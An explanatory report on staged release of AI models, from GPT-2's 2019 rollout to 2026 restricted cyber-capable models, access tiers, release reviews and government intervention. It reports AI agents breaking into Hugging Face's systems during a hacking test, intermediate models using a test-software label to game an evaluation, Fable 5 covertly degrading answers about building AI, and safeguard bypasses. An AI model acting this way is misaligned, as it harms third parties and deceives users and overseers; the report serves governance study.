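# Staged release of AI models and self-imposed review periods compared with external governance

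## Staged release and how the practice began

Staged release is the practice of releasing an artificial intelligence model in steps, with time between them to find problems and decide whether to continue. The company or laboratory that built the model normally chooses the steps. It may also set itself a review period, a stated time after which it promises to report, reassess or decide again. The practice became widely known in 2019, when OpenAI, then a small San Francisco laboratory, released a text-writing model called GPT-2 in four stages over nine months. Developers now use it for their strongest systems. For example, Google at first withheld its Gemini 4 Argon model from the general public in September 2026, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Governments have also begun to make some of these decisions.

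### What it means to release a model

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers the developer adjusts by training the model on a large body of data. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion of them. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

A developer can release a model in two ways. It can publish the weights for download, which is called releasing "open weights". Or it can keep the weights on its own servers and let users send requests and get answers through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software use the model. This is called hosted access.

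Developers can withdraw access to a model only if they host it. Every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's machines, so the developer can turn away a customer, add a filter or switch the model off. A downloaded model is a file on someone else's computer, and the computer's owner can copy it. When OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it acknowledged that determined attackers could fine-tune the models (train them further on chosen examples) to stop them refusing harmful requests, and that it would have no way to add protections or revoke access. OpenAI sells hosted access and so has an interest in this argument, but *Beyond the binary*, a report from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, takes the same view of open weights.

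Developers have used this power. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to disrupt several state-backed hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If those groups had held the weights, they could have run the models on their own hardware without going through OpenAI. Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reported that Anthropic switched off the two models in June 2026, three days after launching them, on the orders of the US government. Such an order could not have recalled weights that people had already downloaded.

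A *release review* is a developer's process of testing a model, weighing the results and deciding whether and how to release it. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance, that triggers stronger safeguards. *Safeguards* are measures that limit misuse or unwanted behaviour, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and checks on who holds an account. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts.

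A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. As OpenAI described the framework in March 2024, it rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats, and the company undertook not to deploy a model rated High or Critical unless safeguards brought the risk down to Medium. A *system card* is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. (For gpt-oss OpenAI wrote a "model card" instead, since other people would be building the systems around the model.)

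Outsiders sometimes take part in a release review without having a say in the decision. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how OpenAI had tested whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger gpt-oss model up to the High threshold. It did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). At the time, it had no safety framework or capability thresholds. It had trained the model on the text of 8 million web pages, only to predict the next word. On familiar subjects the model wrote passable text about half the time, which was startling then. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. So it published only a small version,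 with 124 million parameters (117 million by its count at the time), and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It called the decision an experiment, said it was unsure the decision was right, and promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months.

That announcement did not set out a series of steps. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) pointed out that OpenAI moved from withholding the model to "staged release" only in May. OpenAI then defined the term as the gradual release of a family of models over time.

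| 2019 | Largest public version | Share of full size | Published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 8% | Code for generating text; a technical paper |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes; part of the training text |
| August | 774 million | 50% | The six-month report; a model agreement for sharing unreleased models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A program for detecting GPT-2's output; an updated report |

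OpenAI used the intervals to gather evidence on how easily different users could get coherent text out of each size, how much human labour that took, how soon others would build and publish something equivalent, how people were using the versions already public, and how much demand there was for good uses. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May because it judged that this version carried more risk of misuse than the smallest one but much less than the full model, and that many people could already train something similar. It also began to share the two larger versions privately with partners in AI and security research. These partners formed what is now called an access tier, a group of users who get a model under the same conditions.

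In August, OpenAI published the promised follow-up, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), together with the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. By then it had four research partners. Cornell University was studying whether readers believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies was studying how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon was looking for bias. The University of Texas at Austin was studying whether software could still recognise GPT-2's output after the model was fine-tuned.

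The Cornell researchers found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked out the better samples, as a disinformation campaign would, so the figure reflects human selection as well as the model's output. In a later survey, readers rated the credibility of the 355-million-parameter version at 6.07 out of ten, the 774-million version at 6.72 and the full model at 6.91. In the journal version of the Cornell work, Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) disclosed that OpenAI had given early access under a non-disclosure agreement and that Brundage worked for OpenAI. Kreps's own research funds paid for the study.

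Researchers at Middlebury fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material and generated synthetic propaganda for each ideology. This showed that extremists could do the same, but it was not evidence that any had.

The results on detection were the most discouraging. In August OpenAI estimated that a usable detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Existing methods were in the low to mid 90s, and less accurate once someone had fine-tuned the model. Even at 95% accuracy, most alarms are false when machine-written text is rare. If 100 of every 10,000 posts on a website were machine-written, a detector that was right 95% of the time about both kinds of post would correctly flag 95 of them, but it would also flag 495 of the 9,900 posts that people wrote, so about 84% of its alarms would be false. The detector OpenAI published in November reached about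 95% on text from the full model. OpenAI recommended combining such tools with human judgement and data about where a text came from.

OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because people were running the downloaded versions on their own machines, where OpenAI could not monitor them. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

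OpenAI's use of the credibility results shows how much room the review left for judgement. In August OpenAI wrote that the results made it more cautious about releasing language models. In November it wrote that they made it more inclined to release the full model, which scored only 0.19 points higher than the 774-million version, after a gain of 0.65 points at the previous step. Both readings are defensible. But a developer that compares each version only with the one before can end up releasing a much more credible model through a series of small steps, and OpenAI had not named a score in advance that would stop a release. The August plan said that a partner's finding, or malicious use of the 774-million version, might change the decision on the full model, but it did not say how bad the finding or the misuse would have to be.

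By November, delaying the last step of the release could protect very little. OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, and other developers had released models larger than OpenAI's. OpenAI still kept to its plan, to give the field what it called a "test case" of a complete staged release.

### The charge of a publicity stunt

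Many researchers had thought from the start that there was nothing to protect. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic specialists in language processing had been largely hostile. They complained that the model was merely a bigger copy of an earlier one, and that OpenAI could only be withholding it to generate hype.

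Howard took the matter more seriously and estimated what it would take to train an equivalent model. Ten rented servers with eight graphics processors each could do it in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps double that after trial and error. Somebody willing to wait ten months could buy eight processors and do it for around $20,000. On those figures, withholding the model gave everyone a couple of months to prepare, much as security researchers warn defenders before publishing a software flaw, and Howard thought that worthwhile. It would not stop a foreign government, which could easily afford $100,000, from running a disinformation campaign, but it would keep out small organisations, including those that might build defences. Howard admitted to not knowing whether OpenAI should release the model.

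The argument about defences came up again in August, when Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who had recreated GPT-2, spoke to MIT Technology Review. Cohen said that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because such models were the best tools for detecting their own output. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, approved of a gradual release but questioned the fanfare. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, doubted that staged release had achieved much for a model so easy to copy, but thought the precedent had some use.

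OpenAI replied that it meant to set a precedent. Jack Clark, its policy director, argued that the field would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that if none existed, somebody had to create them. This does not refute the charge that OpenAI wanted publicity, because a precedent works only if people hear about it. Outsiders cannot determine what OpenAI's motives were.

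The staged release did delay public access to a full-size version of the model, but the delay would have been short if other groups had not also held back. Howard was right that others would soon copy the model, yet OpenAI could still write in August that nobody had publicly released a full-size version. Several groups that might have released one had chosen not to. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, had adopted staged release, as had the Allen Institute with the University of Washington. The startup AI21 Labs had published only a 345-million-parameter variant of its text generator.

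### From larger versions to wider groups of users

In June 2020, OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, to a limited group of companies and researchers through an API, instead of releasing the weights in stages as it had with GPT-2. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the weights: selling access would pay for its research, few outsiders could afford to run a model that large, and hosting the model allowed it to respond to misuse. Because it could not foresee every use, it felt safer starting with a few users and broadening access over time than publishing a model whose access it could never adjust. It reviewed each customer's application before it went live, asking how open-ended it was and who would use it, and it cut off uses such as harassment and spam.

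The meaning of "staged release" changed when developers began offering hosted access to models. In 2019, OpenAI released progressively larger versions of GPT-2 to everyone. With hosted access, a developer can keep the model the same and gradually widen access, from a handful of testers to vetted partners (organisations approved to use it early or with fewer restrictions), then paying customers, then anyone. A developer that opens a hosted model to a thousand users can observe the model it intends to release, whereas OpenAI had to guess how the full GPT-2 would behave in the world from the 774-million-parameter version. The developer still has to guess what the next million users will do, and carefully chosen partners may be a poor guide to them. But trials with real users catch problems that laboratory tests miss. After two years of running its API, OpenAI found that misuse had often taken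 different forms from those it had feared most.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out the release options as they had developed between 2018 and 2022, on a scale of six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open, where the training data and all other components are also public. Greater openness makes outside research and auditing easier but risks harder to control. At the hosted, API and downloadable levels, a developer can also choose whether to give the public access or limit it to selected people, which is called "gating".

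Staged release is hard to place on such a scale because the model moves between levels. Solaiman noted that GPT-2 began as "staged" and would now count as "downloadable". The paper also describes a staged release that went wrong. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planned to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days. Solaiman found no standard length for the stages, but judged that substantial research into a model's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

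According to Solaiman, large companies increasingly kept their most powerful models closed or behind an API after GPT-2, while small models tended to stay open. The *International AI Safety Report* estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year. This short lag limits what any one developer can gain by delaying release, as the replication of GPT-2 did in 2019.

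### A developer's promise and an outsider's decision

OpenAI published the six-month report it had promised. It had also set the deadline, picked the partners, decided what counted as evidence and drawn the conclusion, and it could have changed any of these without asking anyone. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" or federal auditors, rather than developers, choose who receives early access, so that testers could publish unflattering results without fear of losing access.

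A restriction looks much the same to the public whoever imposes it. In September 2026 OpenAI decided against releasing its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Three months earlier it had restricted another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the request of the Trump administration, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). The cases differ in who can change the decision. A developer's own promise, whether a review period, a safety framework or a hold (a postponement until some date or condition), binds the developer only until it revises the promise. External governance is control over release by a body that the developer does not run, such as a regulator, a court or a government testing institute. A government's request falls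 between the two, since the company may in principle refuse it. Anthropic called the order that shut down its models in June disproportionate, but it could not carry on as before.

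## How access is widened in steps

A developer that stages a hosted model has to decide who gets it first, what those users may do with it, and what must happen before others get it. In 2026 Anthropic and Google each made these decisions for a model that was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, the software flaws that attackers exploit. Anthropic kept its model from the public for nine weeks and then released a version with extra restrictions. Google waited 13 days. Both companies argued that early access would let defenders repair their software before attackers had equally good tools.

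### Claude Mythos Preview, April to June 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, it gave access to members of a new programme. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the eleven outside launch partners as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Members were to find and fix flaws in their own products and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the work and promised a public report within 90 days.

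Anthropic also said that it needed safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs before the public could use a model this capable. It planned to try them first on a weaker Claude Opus model, where a failure would matter less. It did not say how well the safeguards would have to work.

According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the programme expanded on 2 June to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, each of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. They included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, and Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. It repeated that a general release had to wait for robust safeguards, which it had not yet built and, to its knowledge, no other developer had either.

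One week later Anthropic decided that its safeguards were good enough. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to the partners who already had Mythos Preview (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). These are the same model with different safeguards. When someone sends Fable 5 a prompt, classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) check it for sensitive subjects. If the prompt concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Fable 5 either refuses or passes the request to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice (*Behold Mythos!*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI).

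Anthropic gave some evidence that this worked. By its account, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, and neither they nor participants in a paid bug bounty found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks the model completely. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude 'Fable 5' Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* adds that Anthropic expected the switch to Opus 4.8 to occur in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company had evidently been building these safeguards for some time when it wrote on 2 June that they did not yet exist, and the last test results may have arrived that week. But readers of that announcement could not have guessed that the release was seven days away, because Anthropic had never said what test results it required.

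When the models came back after the US government's June order, Anthropic kept Fable open to all and Mythos limited to vetted partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the same split for version 5.1 in September, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes it for the version released in November. From August, Anthropic also let customers of its scanning product, Claude Security, use Mythos 5 to check their code. The Next Web (2026) noted that the scan gave them no other access to Mythos and that a person had to approve every patch before anyone applied it.

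### What each tier may do

OpenAI released progressively larger versions of GPT-2, then gave progressively more users access to GPT-3. Anthropic now also varies the safeguards by user group. In October 2026, it reorganized its scheme for security professionals into three access tiers and moved the Glasswing members into the highest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the rules.

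| Tier | Security work allowed | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for review | Test tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | Reviewing code, fixing known flaws | Anyone | – | – | 50 of 50 |
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days | 46 of 50 |
| Red Team Access | Authorised mock attacks that test an organisation's defences | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks | 0 of 50 |
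| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None | – |

The last column shows Claude Opus 5.5's results on 50 difficult cyber tasks, from The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards. So above the Defense tier, protection against misuse depends much less on the filters than on whom Anthropic admits and how well it monitors them.

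The checks are heavier for the higher tiers. An individual can get Defense Access with a government identity document and a description of their work. A company that wants Red Team Access must attest to background checks, controlled devices and phishing-resistant logins, and must show that it does red-team work, for instance with a testing accreditation. Anthropic reviews each application for Specialized Access with the US government. Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data, and can narrow or withdraw access when it sees a violation.

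Even so, people without permission can gain access. In its June article on Fable 5, the business-technology site VKTR referred readers to a report that an unauthorised group had got into Anthropic's "most dangerous AI" within days of its launch.

Anthropic mainly gets back a record of use. By default, it keeps prompts to Mythos-class models and their answers for 30 days. CMOtech UK reported that Anthropic does this to catch new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and to reduce false alarms in the filters. Anthropic said it would not train models on this data. The record has gaps because eligible customers who already had an agreement that Anthropic keeps none of their data can keep that agreement.

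Anthropic planned a separate route for biologists, giving a small number of them a version of Mythos 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity safeguards still on. A vetted virologist and a vetted security engineer would therefore each have access to capabilities that the other lacks, so neither one's level of access would rank above the other's.

### Gemini 4 Carbon, October to November 2026

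Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, two weeks after its previous model, Argon, reached paying users. According to *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Cornelißen, 2026), a selection of cyber defenders would get the model that week, then other members of Google's Fairwind programme, and developers, businesses and consumers "as soon as possible". Google gave no date for the wide release. It said it was taking part in voluntary testing by the US government and wanted to adjust its safeguards further first, but did not say how much adjustment would be enough.

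Google DeepMind's Fairwind program has more than 650 partners. It gives priority to defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services (*Fairwind Program*) and, according to Cornelißen, large technology platforms. Applicants go through a background check. Only partners' internal security teams may use the models, and partners must log that use and may not share their access.

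On 10 November Google opened Carbon more widely. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced it for "developers, enterprises, scientists, and consumers". Consumers needed a plan that starts at $100 a month in the United States (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*), and Google gave no timeline for cheaper plans.

| | Claude Mythos Preview | Gemini 4 Carbon |
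|---|---|---|
| First users | About 50 organisations, 11 of them named launch partners | A selection of cyber defenders |
| Length of the restricted stage | 63 days, 7 April to 9 June; Mythos models without the extra safeguards are still restricted | 13 days, 28 October to 10 November |
| Stated condition for widening | Safeguards that block the most dangerous outputs, with no measure of success | None that outsiders could test; Google intended to adjust its safeguards first |
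| What changed before widening | New classifiers, a fallback to a weaker model, outside attacks on the safeguards, a bug bounty | Keverenge's report of the rollout mentions no specific change |
| Who got it next | The general public, as Fable 5 | Subscribers to the most expensive plan, paying developers, businesses |

Thirteen days is very little time to repair software, but it may be enough to watch how a few hundred careful users behave and to tune the filters. Defenders may also have started earlier than the dates suggest. According to Cornelißen, the security company Wiz was already finding flaws with Argon on 19 August, almost two months before Google released the model generally.

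While access was limited, outsiders had to trust much of what Google said about Carbon. Constantin (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*, relayed Google's claims that serious misbehaviour alerts in its internal coding environments had fallen by almost 80% and that Carbon made about half as many unsupported statements as Argon. An independent index had ranked the model's general ability, but Cornelißen observed that nobody outside the programme could check claims like Google's.

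### Whether a head start leads to repairs

Anthropic wrote in June that many other developers would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. The argument for a restricted stage is that defenders who get such a model first can find and fix flaws in their own systems before that happens. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* calls this period an "adaptation window". But finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone has written a patch and they have installed it.

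In an update of 22 May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. In October it reported at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities for April to July, based on a survey of only some partners.

Neither number measures repairs, and there is no public total of repairs to the partners' own software. Anthropic gives the examples of Mozilla, which fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, and Palo Alto Networks, whose release contained over five times as many patches as usual. Anthropic picked these cases, but they make it plausible that a company with its own engineers can use early access to make its products safer.

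The record for open-source software is public and much worse. Anthropic has used Mythos Preview and other Claude models to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it publishes running totals on a dashboard. It also publishes a ledger with a coded fingerprint of each flaw it has reported or plans to report, so that anyone can later check the flaw's details against it. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the first patch count in May. The September figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), and the latest figures come from the dashboard, which Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 November.

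| 2026 | Possible flaws found | Listed in the ledger | Marked fixed in the ledger | Patched, according to the dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | – | – | 97 |
| Early September | 26,153 | 2,736 | 202 | 421 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 7,349 | 217 | 629 |

Critics have mostly quoted the ledger. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, called the 217 fixes "a staggering failure" in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and counted only 15 new ones since September. The dashboard shows 208 new patches over the same period. Garrity had noticed the mismatch in September and suspected that nobody was reviewing the ledger properly. He may be right, but the mismatch could also be partly due to timing, because Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches. The ledger almost certainly undercounts repairs. Garrity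 himself found 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger.

Repair is slow even by the dashboard's figures. By 2 November Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, and the people who maintain the code had patched about 12% of them. Some of the remaining 4,458 will turn out to be false alarms or duplicates, but at the autumn's pace of about 26 patches a week, working through them all would take more than three years, longer than the 6 to 12 months that Anthropic expected its lead to last.

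In May, Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number of patches. It was still early in the 90 days that the software industry normally allows between finding a flaw and publishing it. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic misses those patches. And the maintainers receiving its reports already had too many. The first explanation has since become weaker. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May, so even if all 421 patches counted in early September were for those flaws, maintainers had fixed only about a quarter of them after more than three months.

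Most of the delay comes before a maintainer hears anything. One of six outside security firms first has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate flaws. The maintainer, often a volunteer in open source, then has to design a patch. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, according to the May update, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

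Anthropic instead began to send more reports without review, some of them at maintainers' request. These made up 3,225 of the 5,087 reports by November. In October it also launched a tool that lets maintainers order a scan and sort the results themselves. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes how this went for Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that curl had published by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity and nine had not yet been assessed. This is only one project, but it suggests that skipping the review leaves the work to maintainers, who have the least time for it.

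The curl results are also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of the flaws its reviewers examined were real. The claim covers only reports that the outside firms had checked. Anthropic also counts a flaw as real even if somebody else had already reported it or the maintainer does not intend to fix it, so the figure is a poor measure of how many reports were useful. Claude's severity ratings are doubtful too. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

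Garrity adds that attackers have used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws. This is limited evidence, because the count doesn't distinguish flaws that were never dangerous from flaws that someone repaired in time. The security writer Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic withheld the details and expected the public to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, and the ledger's fingerprints partly address his objection, but outsiders can't use them until the details are published.

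If thousands of flaws are still open, releasing an unrestricted model would be more dangerous, which is an argument for extending the restricted stage. But more time alone will not clear the backlog. Between early September and early November, Anthropic's models found 11,813 new candidate flaws, while maintainers patched 208 flaws. Too few people are available to check and repair flaws, and early access to a tool for finding them does little to change that.

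Faster repair does not always require a restricted model. Anthropic reported in its May update that Claude Security customers had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy. It attributed the speed to these companies fixing their own code, without having to go through volunteers.

In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for groups that help open-source maintainers, on top of $4 million in donations in April. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* says that the fund will support patching, the automation of patching, and designs that rule out whole classes of attack. However, the $35 million is in credits for using Claude, which cannot pay volunteers for the time they spend checking patches.

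### Who has to wait

Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, which about 200 organisations had at the time. Starting with the makers of widely used software is a sensible way to ration access, because one repair by Microsoft or the Linux Foundation protects everyone who uses the product. It also means that most of the first users are large organisations, while smaller ones, such as a small company that supplies software to a hospital, have to wait.

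Some of those first users, including CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, sell security products, which they could improve with Mythos Preview while competitors outside the programme could not. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued that selective access gives AI companies a say in which defenders can use the most advanced capabilities, in a field where success used to depend on talent, data and infrastructure. OpenAI has a similar trusted-access programme.

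Outsiders cannot easily judge whether Anthropic chose well, because it declined to name the 150 organisations it added in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). A news report quoted in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* said they came from countries friendly to the United States, such as Japan, Germany and India. People in other countries benefit from patches to widely used software, but their defenders cannot use the model on local systems.

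The October rules let in many more people. Independent researchers and volunteers can now apply for Defense Access, and a small testing firm without accreditation can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. The price per million input tokens (short pieces of text) has also fallen, from $25 for Mythos Preview to $8 for Mythos 5.2. Fairwind remains a programme for governments, infrastructure operators and big platforms.

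A developer can also use a tier to protect its own business. When Anthropic's Fable 5 came out, it gave deliberately worse answers to prompts about building advanced AI systems, without warning users. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball, quoted in DeepLearning.AI's article, called this "shockingly hostile". Anthropic quickly changed the rule, and Fable 5 now refuses such prompts or passes them to a weaker model and tells the user. The article objects that the remaining restriction still hampers people who might compete with Anthropic.

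In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually be best suited to run large security projects like Glasswing. In November, Anthropic was still deciding for itself who could use Mythos, and consulting the US government about the highest tier.

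## What a release review examines and who decides

In 2026 Anthropic and Google each opened a restricted model to more users without first saying what test results would justify doing so. Such decisions follow a release review, which can end in a release, a restriction, a hold or a cancellation. OpenAI reached all four outcomes with its Astra models in less than two months. In August it held back GPT-6 Astra because the model might be too good at hacking. On 3 September it released the model but limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

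### Capability tests and thresholds

A review normally starts with what the model can do, because that determines how strong its safeguards have to be. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches Critical, the Preparedness Framework's top level for cybersecurity, if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many important, well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help. The second is that, given only a broad goal, it can devise a new way of attacking a well-defended target and carry out the whole attack.

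OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had come to that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. Such uncertainty is a sensible trigger for precautions, because confirming the rating took more than three weeks, during which OpenAI would otherwise have worked on a possibly dangerous model under its old security rules. OpenAI also told the US government that it planned to delay the release. It did so voluntarily, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

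On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating, the first it had given any model (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra had scored 100% on an existing test of writing attacks for known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

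Testers can try to demonstrate the ability in the cyber threshold directly. They can't safely do that in biology, so OpenAI uses substitute tests and has to choose a pass mark for each. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests of laboratory troubleshooting that OpenAI uses for the High level. Astra scored 56% on virology questions, above the pass mark of 31%, which is roughly what a virologist in the top fifth would score. It scored 41% on errors in published laboratory protocols, below the pass mark of 54%.

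The scoring rules can decide the result. On a third test, Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly, below the 80% threshold. But it had refused many questions, and a model that refuses may still know the answer, so OpenAI also calculates a score that counts refusals as correct. Astra scored 90% by that measure. It passed three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High.

To test whether Astra had reached the Critical level in biology, OpenAI used one older test and three new ones. It set the pass marks for the new tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledged that setting them was difficult. Astra did not reach the pass mark on any of the four tests. OpenAI also retired two older tests. In one of them, some intermediate versions of the model had used a label in the test software to determine how many correct answers to look for. A capability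 rating therefore depends on many choices by the developer, and some of the tests behind it will turn out to be faulty.

### Reviews before internal use

A developer's staff use a model before the public does, and a model that can break into well-defended systems can do damage from inside the company. In a recent case that did not involve Astra, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, while working on a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, and did not learn of the break-in until a week later, as Fortune (2026) reported on 1 September.

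When OpenAI found on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, it paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described a broader slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries things and gets rewarded for success) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold.

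OpenAI also announced new requirements for training. It would isolate risky work more strictly from the internet and ask for stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It would also monitor all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. Previously, it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models did.

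The two-week pause was the first time OpenAI had paused any of its development over safety, Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August. The Preparedness Framework probably did not trigger it, although Fortune noted that the framework committed OpenAI to a pause once a model reached Critical. On 18 August, OpenAI described the pause as already over, so it must have begun before the finding about Astra. OpenAI later said it had paused after the Hugging Face incident to make its training systems more secure.

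On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large run, saying that the new requirements were in place. It kept some smaller experimental runs on hold.

OpenAI now also reviews models before releasing them to its own staff. Astra had to pass a test of its behaviour before staff could use it. OpenAI then staged the internal release, restricting access for an initial period before making Astra widely available as a coding assistant. OpenAI says this experience shaped the safeguards it later put on the public version.

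### Testing the safeguards

OpenAI had to guard against the risk that attackers might use Astra and the risk that Astra might attack something without being asked. To guard against attackers, OpenAI relies on the model's trained refusals, filters that check requests and answers, and later investigation of suspicious accounts.

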